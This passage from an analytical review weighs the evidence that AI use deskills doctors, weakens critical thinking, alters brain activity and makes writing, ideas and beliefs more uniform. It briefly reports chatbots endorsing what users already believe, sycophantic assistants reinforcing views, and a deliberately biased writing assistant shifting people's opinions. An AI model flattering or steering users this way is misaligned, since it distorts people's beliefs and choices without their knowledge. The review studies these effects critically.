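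*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, and those with high detection rates at the start kept improving even without AI. Doctors with low rates showed no significant change.

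An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, goes too far in calling this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. There was no comparison group that never used AI, so nobody can tell whether the doctors would have improved faster without it. The research team also included developers of the AI system, as the editorial acknowledges. Still, the doctors showed no steep, steadily worsening loss of skill over three years, which is long enough for one to appear.

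There is much less evidence outside endoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, bases its main findings on nine studies. Only the Polish study tested doctors' unaided skill after they had used AI, and none of the nine came from pathology. The review leaves out the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so its account of the evidence is bleaker than it should be. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review of AI in ultrasound, finds no direct evidence of skill loss among sonographers.

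Skill loss is a concern in radiology even where AI clearly helps patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do, and so less practice, but the trial did not test how well they could read scans without AI afterwards.

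### Trainees who may never learn

Experienced doctors learned their skills before AI arrived, but Ke and colleagues warn in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article that medical students may never acquire them. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) sets out the three ways Ke and colleagues think this could happen. Because AI supplies the diagnosis, students may not learn to reason through a case. They may not learn when to trust its answers and when to check them, and they may lose the habit of noticing that they are unsure. A student who correctly diagnoses twenty cases of chest pain with AI could have all three problems without her teachers noticing, because her answers would look the same as those of a student who understood the cases.

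Ke and colleagues distinguish never-skilling from mis-skilling, in which students learn AI's mistakes as medical fact. More accurate systems should reduce mis-skilling but not never-skilling.

There is little evidence for never-skilling in medicine, as its proponents accept. Developments Today reports that Ke and colleagues rely on learning theory and early signs from outside medicine. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, calls the idea a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon. Results like those from the trial of software engineers, in which those with AI learned less about a new library, make the idea plausible.

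The theory is mixed. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Ke and colleagues draw on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners becomes useless or distracting once they know more. By itself, this effect is an odd reason to keep AI away from beginners, since guidance helps them most. The argument works only if AI gives them answers instead of guidance.

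Some small studies suggest that trainees can learn from AI. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to assess breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because each group had only about four people.

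The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* covers two studies of medical students reading X-rays. Students who trained with AI on 100 hip X-rays got better at finding fractures, while students who used it on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. The chest task was also harder, and the AI was less accurate at it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better at colonoscopy, but the study covered only six doctors and used existing records.

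Most of these studies concern recognising something in an image, and a student can learn what a fracture looks like from an X-ray that AI has marked. Ke and colleagues are mainly worried about clinical reasoning, which involves deciding what to ask a patient, what to rule out and when to stop looking. A student who is given a finished diagnosis doesn't learn from it how to question the next patient.

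### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or else practise on a simulator. Aviation has adopted a version of both. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good and the workload is low. Simulator training is compulsory, and the European Union requires 48 hours every three years. Since 2019, American airlines have also had to use simulators to train pilots to recover from stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the situation that the crew of flight 447 failed to handle.

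Doctors have proposed similar measures. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular work or simulation with AI off, and to separately track doctors' performance with and without AI. Ong and colleagues suggest a minimum amount of unaided practice, simulations in which the AI fails, and unannounced periods without AI. They point out that few specialties measure individual doctors' performance after their final exams. British screening for diabetic eye disease is an exception, because it regularly tests the people who grade the images. Ke and colleagues propose that students first show they can reason without AI, then practise finding its mistakes, and only then use it with patients under supervision.

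Nobody has shown that any of these measures prevents skill loss in medicine. Mori told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now". Ong and colleagues write that skill decay in aviation is reversible if airlines address it, but they cite no data for this. Airline safety has improved greatly, but aircraft, weather forecasting and air traffic control have also improved. In 2016, the US transport department's inspector general found that the aviation regulator had no good way to check whether pilots were keeping up their manual skills.

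The studies of pilots partly support the idea that practice preserves skill. Long-haul pilots who had recently flown by hand were more precise. But in Casner's study, pilots had mostly kept their hand control and instead had difficulty working out where they were. Pilots will get little practice at this if they switch off the autopilot on a clear day but leave the map display on.

The Polish study casts some doubt on whether AI-off days would preserve doctors' skills. Its doctors did 648 examinations without AI in about three months, and if AI caused the fall in detection, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. However, they were not deliberately practising. Nobody told them afterwards what they had missed, so a doctor whose attention had slipped had no way to know.

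A trial could test whether feedback helps doctors keep their skills. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to work without AI, with AI every day, or with AI plus regular unaided sessions in which a second doctor immediately re-examined each patient and reported any missed growths. Every doctor would then examine patients without AI, and a second doctor would check each patient again. Counting the growths missed in the same patient would remove the main doubt about the Polish result, which is that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

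Such practice may harm patients, whereas a pilot's mistake in a simulator harms nobody. A patient examined on a day without AI may go home with an adenoma that the system would have marked. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead, but they would only practise spotting growths, not the hand movements that bring hidden ones into view.

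## Surveys, chat logs and brain recordings

The most quoted evidence about everyday reliance on chatbots comes from questionnaires, a small study of brain activity and records of what users type. Questionnaires and chat logs cover far more people than most of the controlled trials, but they make it harder to tell what AI caused.

### A survey of self-rated critical thinking

Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom for *AI Tools in Society*, recruiting them through social media. Nearly half had a doctorate. He concluded that people who use AI more have weaker critical thinking skills, largely because they offload more of their thinking.

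The questionnaire measured all three things by asking people about themselves, mostly on six-point scales. Questions about AI use gave virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, so the answers may have little to do with chatbots. The questions about cognitive offloading asked, for instance, how often people used search engines or relied on a phone to remember things, and none of them mentioned AI.

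The critical thinking score came from eight questions, such as how often people compare sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news. No critical thinking question in the published questionnaire has a right or wrong answer, so a careful person who knows how often she skips such checks could score lower than a careless person who overrates himself. PsyPost (2025) nevertheless said that the survey included performance-based evaluations, and Gerlich cites an established test, the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, as one of his models.

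The size of the correlation is also uncertain. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common. The paper reports the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table (24% shared variation) and −0.68 in another (46%). Gerlich also ran a regression that predicted critical thinking from AI use and seven other terms, which together explained 24% of the variation. Adding terms to this kind of regression can't lower the share it explains, so −0.68 looks wrong if both analyses used the same scores.

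The paper still has other discrepancies, even though the journal corrected it in September 2025. The table that is supposed to compare critical thinking across levels of AI use has no row for AI use, and several of its figures are identical to those for a different question, about how often people do things that need deep concentration. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026), critics of another paper in the field, by Baldeo, found that its descriptive statistics didn't match its results, and its journal is investigating.

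Gerlich's survey is reasonable evidence that people who report heavy use of digital assistants also report checking information less, but it is weak evidence about any individual. His most flexible model explained 37% of the variation in critical thinking scores, but only about 12% when he tested it on people whose data he hadn't used to fit it.

### Why the mediation analysis doesn't establish cause

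Gerlich used a mediation analysis to argue that AI use weakens critical thinking through offloading. Such an analysis splits an association into a part that runs through a third factor and a part that doesn't:

$$c = ab + c'$$

Here $c$ is the total association between AI use and critical thinking, $a$ is the association between AI use and offloading, and $b$ is the association between offloading and critical thinking among people who use AI equally. $c'$ is the part of $c$ that offloading does not statistically account for. Gerlich estimated a total association of −0.42, with offloading accounting for −0.25 of it.

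The equation holds regardless of the direction of causation. Gerlich's second set of correlations is enough to do the calculation in both directions. The correlations are 0.72 between AI use and offloading, −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking, and −0.75 between offloading and critical thinking.

| Assumed order of causes | Total | Through offloading | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use leads to offloading, which weakens critical thinking | −0.68 | −0.39 | −0.29 |
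| Weak critical thinking leads to offloading, which leads to AI use | −0.68 | −0.36 | −0.32 |

Offloading "explains" 57% of the association in the first row and 53% in the second. The data fit both accounts, and Gerlich's result depends on assuming the first. He acknowledges that the survey relied on self-reports and proposes experiments and multi-year studies to test for cause.

### Three ways to get the correlation without harm

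The second row describes one alternative, that people who were never keen on checking sources use AI more. A student who finds comparing three articles tedious will welcome a tool that summarises them, but she would have scored low even before chatbots existed.

Age and education might also affect both AI use and critical thinking. In Gerlich's survey, the youngest participants used AI most and rated their critical thinking lowest. Education correlated with AI use at −0.34 and with critical thinking at 0.34. Adjusting for education only reduces the correlation between AI use and critical thinking from −0.49 to −0.42, so education as he measured it explains little of the association. Age might explain more, but the regression he describes as controlling for demographic variables doesn't include it.

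The third possibility is that people misjudge themselves. Two people might each check one news story in five, and one might call that "often" and the other "rarely". If heavy AI users have read many warnings about AI, they may judge themselves more harshly. Several of Gerlich's interviewees feared they were losing their ability to think, and *PAUSE* cites a 2024 study in which students who used ChatGPT heavily reported growing difficulty retaining knowledge. They may be right, but the Turkish students who did worse after using ordinary chat didn't notice, so people's impressions of how AI has affected them are unreliable, whether good or bad.

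### How much effort office workers say they make

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using AI in their jobs and described how much critical thinking each had involved. The main result, summarised in THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), was that people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

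Less effort need not mean worse thinking. A shop manager who used to spend an hour writing a product description may now spend ten minutes checking an AI's draft. She would truthfully report less effort, but whether the description is worse depends on which mistakes she misses, and a survey of effort doesn't measure that.

Confidence in AI may also be justified. People who use it for tasks it does well have good reason to trust it and check it less. Microsoft Research, where several of the researchers behind Lee's survey worked, says people may review AI output less critically when they think little is at stake, and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. That is a sensible use of time if they judge the stakes correctly. But in Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, which gives some reason to think that the pattern in Lee's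 survey includes misplaced trust.

In Fortune, *AI might already be warping our brains* (Berger, 2025) went further, reporting a warning that AI leaves judgement and critical thinking "atrophied and unprepared". The phrase comes from Lee and colleagues' explanation of Bainbridge's argument about automation. Detecting atrophy would require testing people's judgement at least twice, and their survey didn't test it at all.

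### Writing essays with electrodes on

In a four-month study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. Each participant kept the same condition for three sessions. Only 18 people completed a fourth session, in which nine ChatGPT users wrote without it and nine people who had written unaided used it.

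The most striking result was that, after the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly from the essay they had just written, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small study.

The meaning of the gap is less clear. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, suggest that AI-written sentences may be more complex and therefore harder to repeat. They doubt that reciting one sentence measures learning, and think it matters more whether people understood their own arguments. Kosmyna's team asked about that too but, according to the critique, didn't report the answers. People also remember text better when they wrote it themselves, and ChatGPT users may have written little of theirs. The woman who changed two words of her letter would probably struggle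 to quote it. That doesn't show that her memory is worse, but it will be a problem when she has to explain to her brother what she meant.

The brain recordings came from electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers estimated how strongly activity at one electrode influenced activity at another, a measure called connectivity. They reported that connectivity was strongest in people without tools, weaker in those with a search engine and weakest in those with ChatGPT.

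Lower connectivity during a task isn't a sign of damage. Leg sensors would record less activity in someone taking a lift than in someone climbing the stairs, but they wouldn't show that the first person's legs had weakened. Stanković and colleagues add that connectivity can vary with attention, strategy and motivation. The ChatGPT users were also doing a somewhat different task, since they spent part of the session reading the chatbot's output.

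Only the fourth session could show whether any effect lasted after people stopped using ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users had reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement. But these users were writing unaided in the laboratory for the first time, while the people who had never had a tool had already done so three times. Everyone was also returning to a familiar topic. Stanković and colleagues recommend adding people who write on a familiar topic with the same tool as before, to help separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of practice.

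### Criticisms of the statistics

Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80% chance, the same formula gives about 100. With 54 people and three sessions, the chance of detecting such an effect is roughly 50%. The fourth session had nine people in each half, enough to detect only very large effects.

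Small studies can also produce inflated estimates. If only the largest differences are statistically significant, the ones researchers report will tend to be larger than the true effect.

Another problem is the number of comparisons. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance, a standard test for differences between groups, on connections between electrodes. If there were no real differences, about 50 of 1,000 tests would still be significant at the usual 5% threshold. They say they corrected for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but Stanković and colleagues couldn't tell from the paper which results had been corrected or how strictly.

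The counts of "significant connections" are also easy to misread. The paper calls a connection significant if it is significantly stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections doesn't necessarily have less brain activity overall. ChatGPT users had more of these connections than people without tools in the beta band, and more than search engine users in some bands. The quoting results are inconsistent too. According to the results section, people who had switched away from ChatGPT quoted more accurately in the fourth session than people who had switched to it, but the discussion section states the opposite.

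### What "cognitive debt" means

The paper's subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", which implies that using ChatGPT now makes thinking harder later. The evidence for this comes from the fourth session. Stanković and colleagues also point out that people who used a search engine had outside help, yet quoted as accurately as those without tools. If debt grew with every task handed over, the search engine group should have quoted somewhat less accurately.

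Other researchers use the phrase differently. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the debt metaphor to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who used it in 1992 for the problems that releasing immature code causes later. Choudhuri and colleagues, who surveyed 299 science and engineering students, describe a cycle in which delegating to AI weakens skills and weaker skills lead to more delegating. Storey uses "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of shared understanding of its software, which could happen even if each programmer were as able as ever.

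In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann answer "No!" when asked whether chatbots make people dumber, and ask journalists to avoid words such as "brain rot" and "damage". They also said in 2025 that peer review had only just begun. But in the paper's abstract, Kosmyna and her colleagues claim that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" over four months. "Underperformed" is a misleading word for a difference in brain connectivity, because nobody knows how much connectivity a good essay requires.

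### A week of conversations with Claude

Questionnaires and laboratory essays reveal little about what people ask chatbots in private. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

They looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A chatbot might tell the sister that her brother is a narcissist, decide for her who behaved worse, or write the message she sends him. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm.

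One Claude model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. It also rated signs of risk, including emotional attachment and vulnerability, and looked for evidence that harm had already happened, such as a user expressing regret.

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
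|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |
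| Signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Severe cases are rare, but if all chatbots together had 100 million conversations a day and behaved like Claude, about 76,000 a day would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The most common problem was that the chatbot endorsed what the user already believed. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, sometimes more than 100 times, and apparently sent them with little or no change. Some users later regretted sending AI-drafted messages and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

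The rates depend on how accurate the classifier was. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. False alarms can also inflate the rates for rare categories. If the classifier wrongly rated one in every 2,000 harmless conversations severe, those errors would make up roughly two thirds of the 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, because screening missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, and people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

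Users seem to like these conversations. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Their share of rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

### What a log leaves out

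For privacy reasons, the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the sister had asked for one letter that year or one every day. They also couldn't know what she would have written by herself. If she is usually too angry to write anything she stands by, the chatbot's letter may express her values better than her own would.

The study was also not designed to measure lost ability. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens in a situation, and say it can happen to people whose abilities are intact. A lost skill counts as disempowerment only if a person needed it to see the world accurately, know what matters to her or act on it. The ability to work out why a brother is angry is probably one of those skills.

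Researchers could learn more from a chat log if they linked it, with permission, to information from outside the chat. For example, they could ask a sample of users a month later whether they had sent the message and still agreed with what it said.

### Older people and everyday technology

Older people who use computers and smartphones tend to decline more slowly than those who don't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if offloading to devices generally weakened the mind. In 2025, Jared Benge and Michael Scullin pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 adults, whose average age was about 69. People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. If 20% of non-users were impaired, for example, about 10% of users would be. In studies that followed people over time, cognitive decline was about 26% slower among users.

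Here too, the association may have little to do with the technology. Someone in the early stages of dementia may give up online banking because she can no longer manage it, long before she gets a diagnosis. Richer, healthier and better-educated people also use more technology and have a lower risk of dementia. Benge and Scullin found that the association remained after researchers adjusted for such differences, but adjustments may not fully remove the effect of differences that were poorly measured.

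People with failing memories may use technology less because it demands effort. This is the reverse of the first objection to Gerlich's survey, that weaker thinkers may use AI more because it saves them effort. Whether users appear better or worse than non-users depends partly on how difficult the tool is. Chatbots are easy to use, so they may attract people who would have given up on a spreadsheet. Future surveys could therefore find more cognitive impairment among AI users even if AI does no harm.

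The benefit, if it is real, may not extend to chatbots. Most of these studies examined the use of computers, phones and the internet before chatbots became common. Learning to use a new device is mental exercise, and email helps people stay in touch. The participants had also learned to read, write and argue long before they could hand those tasks to a machine. The studies' results are therefore more relevant to deskilling than to never-skilling.

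### Following the same people for years

Studies that test the same people repeatedly can at least show what changed first. Gawon Cho and colleagues followed 18,154 Americans who were aged 50 to 64 and free of dementia at the start, half of them for about eight years or more. In 2023 they reported that regular internet users had about half the risk of dementia that other participants had. Because everyone started without dementia, it's less likely that the illness had already led some people to stop using the internet. It's still possible, though, because dementia can develop over a decade or longer.

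A much smaller study of satellite navigation found signs of harm. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested the spatial memory of 50 drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. The spatial memory of those who had used satellite navigation more between the tests declined more steeply. The skill that declined was the one they had handed over to the device, which fits the pattern with calculators and search engines. But 13 people are too few to establish harm, and some may have used the device more because their sense of direction was already getting worse.

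Long-term evidence on AI is harder to interpret. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial followed only 13 doctors, and the comparisons in the ALEKS records are mainly between successive groups of students.

A better study would test several thousand people's reasoning and writing each year, without AI, and record their chatbot use from logs instead of asking them to estimate it. If AI weakens thinking, heavy use in one year should predict a fall in scores by the next. Low scores should predict a later rise in use if weaker thinkers are drawn to AI. Something else, such as illness or a new job, could still affect both use and scores. Researchers could reduce that problem by offering a random half of the participants a free subscription and comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't.

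## Whether AI makes writing, ideas and public knowledge more uniform

Testing people one at a time, even for years, can't show whether they are becoming more alike, because variety is a property of a group.

### Measuring variety

Suppose a town asks its residents what to do with an empty shop, and they come up with ten equally popular ideas. A researcher could count the distinct ideas, or calculate the chance that two residents picked at random would give the same one:

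$$P(\text{same idea}) = p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_{10}^2$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of residents with the first idea, and so on. Each share is 0.1, so the chance is 10 × 0.01, or 10%.

Then 60% of the residents ask a chatbot, which suggests a repair café to all of them. The other 40% stay evenly spread across all ten ideas, including the repair café. The repair café now has the support of 64% of residents, and each of the other nine ideas has 4%. The chance of a match is $0.64^2 + 9 \times 0.04^2$, or about 42%.

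There are still ten distinct ideas, so a researcher who only counted them would not notice the change. Each resident may also have a better idea than before, if the repair café is a good one. But the council is worse off, because it wanted options to choose from. Five residents picked at random would have offered an average of 4.1 different ideas before the chatbot and would offer 2.7 after it.

Stories and essays are harder to sort into matching ideas, so most studies measure the similarity between pairs of texts. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar content should get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ is

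$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of the lists' overall size. Identical texts score 1. Unrelated texts should score near 0, but some programs score them above 0.9.

Length can badly distort this measure. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With one program, the average similarity was 0.90 at 10 words and 0.97 at 150, although the commenters and topics were the same. An earlier study by Liu reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit, unlike liberals', became more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of the difference between the two groups remained.

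### Stories written with AI ideas

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on uniformity. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. A random third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

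Writers who could get five ideas from AI produced stories that readers rated 8% more novel and 9% more useful, meaning suitable for the audience and publishable. The gains were largest for writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test and almost zero for the highest scorers.

The stories also became more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the others in its group, and access to five made it 0.72 points more similar. These effects are small on the full scale, but the unaided stories' scores spanned only about 8 points. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but readers have a narrower range of stories to choose from.

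Liu and Shu checked this result with three other embedding programs, and the stories in the one-idea group were still more alike under all three. The AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer. After adjusting for length, the effect measured by the program least suited to the task was 0.21 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A common correction, which subtracts the average of all the texts and rescales what is left, made the AI-assisted stories look more varied than the others. Liu and Shu show that the rescaling causes this reversal, so the original finding stands, but a careless choice of method could have hidden it.

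### Brainstorming and pooled results

Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch compared the ideas of people who brainstormed the same problem with ChatGPT or without AI. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". None of the ideas from people working without AI overlapped. Across five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced the variety of ideas in 37 of 45 comparisons.

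The 94% figure depends on how many people took part. If any two ideas have a 5% chance of overlapping, an idea has about a 37% chance of overlapping with at least one other in a group of 10, and a 77% chance in a group of 30. So a high figure can come from modest similarity between pairs. The contrast with the people who had no AI is still striking.

Pooled estimates of how much AI reduces variety have shrunk as studies have accumulated. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) found that variety fell by 0.86 standard deviations, based on only six results. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found an average effect of 0.33, according to *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). The effect was larger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they listed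 uses for a paperclip. This makes sense if a defined problem has a few obvious good answers, which a chatbot will usually suggest first.

An effect of 0.33 would be hard to notice in a class of thirty, but it may matter more when millions of people use the same system. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that variety fell further as a larger share of people worked with the same AI agent, while the quality of each piece improved.

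### Whether different models give different answers

People might avoid this problem by using different chatbots, but only if the chatbots' answers differ. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. A typical model did as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did.

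In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues called this similarity between models the "Artificial Hivemind". They asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. There were also many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. Two answers picked at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time.

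Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this is still a great deal of agreement, but they object to how Jiang's team measured it. The team treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. But 20–32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. "Time" was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and Jiang's team had not asked any people for metaphors, so many people might say "river" too.

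The rare comparisons are relevant to Peterson's model of knowledge collapse, in which AI leaves out uncommon ideas altogether. Here the AI systems did produce uncommon ideas, but seldom unless someone asked for them.

### Uniform wording

The evidence is strongest for wording. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and had three older models rewrite thousands of them. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), rewriting reduced variation in the texts' complexity by 21–50% and made software six percentage points less accurate at guessing the writer's personal characteristics. People who know a writer's style may lose similar clues when a chatbot rewrites the text.

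In 87% of cases, the original and rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning, which suggests that the models mostly kept what people had to say. But a high score is evidence of this only if unrelated texts score much lower, and Liu and Shu's results show that whether they do depends on the program used to calculate the score.

Words typical of AI writing have also spread into speech. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues had ChatGPT edit human texts to find the words it uses more often than people do, then searched transcripts of about 740,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts. Words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became abruptly more common after ChatGPT's release. Some speakers were probably reading scripts that AI had helped to write, so the result may partly reflect changes in writing. Scripts are less likely to explain the change in podcasts, but speakers can pick up a word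 from a chatbot, or from a colleague who uses one, without adopting anyone's opinions.

Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha tested whether AI makes people from one culture write more like people from another. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as a favourite food or festival, with or without AI suggestions that completed their sentences. The suggestions made Indian participants' essays more like American ones. Indians kept 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, although the suggestions suited Americans better and saved them more time. Some suggestions also changed the content, for example by proposing Christmas as the festival. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites this experiment among others to argue that homogenisation affects more than style. The experiment shows that AI suggestions can change both wording and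 content, though someone who has already decided to write about Diwali can ignore them.

### Uniform ideas

Computer code makes it easier to separate how people express a solution from the solution itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 entries to 285 programming contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers often have to choose an arbitrary starting number, called a seed, for steps that involve chance. Many choose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among entries that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% in May 2026.

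The rest of the code became more alike in wording too, especially in variable names and routine steps such as loading data. But Burtch found no significant convergence in contestants' approaches. He suggests that contestants tell the AI which approach they want and leave the details to it, so only the details converge. If he is right, ideas should also converge in tasks where people let the AI choose the approach.

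Burtch's evidence for this contrast between wording and approach is mixed. Approaches may have converged as fast as wording did, since the interval for the monthly change in their average similarity is wide enough to include that rate. His other measure, which estimates how many independent directions a contest's entries cover, supports the contrast better because it fell clearly for wording but not for approach. However, approaches were slightly more similar in contests with more AI-written comments. Kaggle also rewards contestants for beating one another, which gives them a reason to try something different.

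Essays that AI writes from scratch also vary less in content than human essays. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human-written essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by GPT-4. This shows what could happen if people submitted AI essays unchanged, not what happens when they edit an AI draft.

In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues compared scientific papers that used AI methods with papers that did not, covering 41.3 million in all. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the AI papers covered a range of topics nearly 5% narrower. Most of the AI papers used it to analyse data rather than to write or suggest ideas. AI works best where data are plentiful, which may have drawn scientists towards those topics. The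 review *AI and jobs* (2025) reports a similar narrowing among 52,000 online chess players, whose opening moves became more alike after they used AI to analyse their games.

### Uniform beliefs

There is much less evidence that AI makes people believe the same things. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned that way. Particle News' *Study finds AI tools shift opinions* reports a similar result from a more recent experiment in *Science Advances*.

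These experiments show that an assistant can change people's opinions, at least for the duration of a survey. Beliefs across a country would become more uniform only if the main assistants moved opinions in the same direction and the changes lasted. If assistants instead reinforced each user's existing views, as sycophantic ones tend to, people's beliefs would move further apart.

Liu and Shu found that the language of left-wing and right-wing commenters in two Reddit forums became more alike, but this happened between 2019 and 2022 and had stopped before ChatGPT was released. Similar language also doesn't show that people hold similar beliefs, since two people can use the same words to argue for and against a tax.

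### After people stop using AI

Variety should return when people stop using a chatbot if they only copied its ideas, but it might not if they absorbed its way of thinking.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, had 61 students do creative tasks for a week. Half used ChatGPT on the middle five days, and everyone worked without it on the first and last days. The ChatGPT users produced better ideas while they had it, but the advantage mostly disappeared when they lost it. A month later, all the students listed uses for a sponge without AI. The former ChatGPT users' ideas were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the other group. The two groups' scores had been almost identical at the start.

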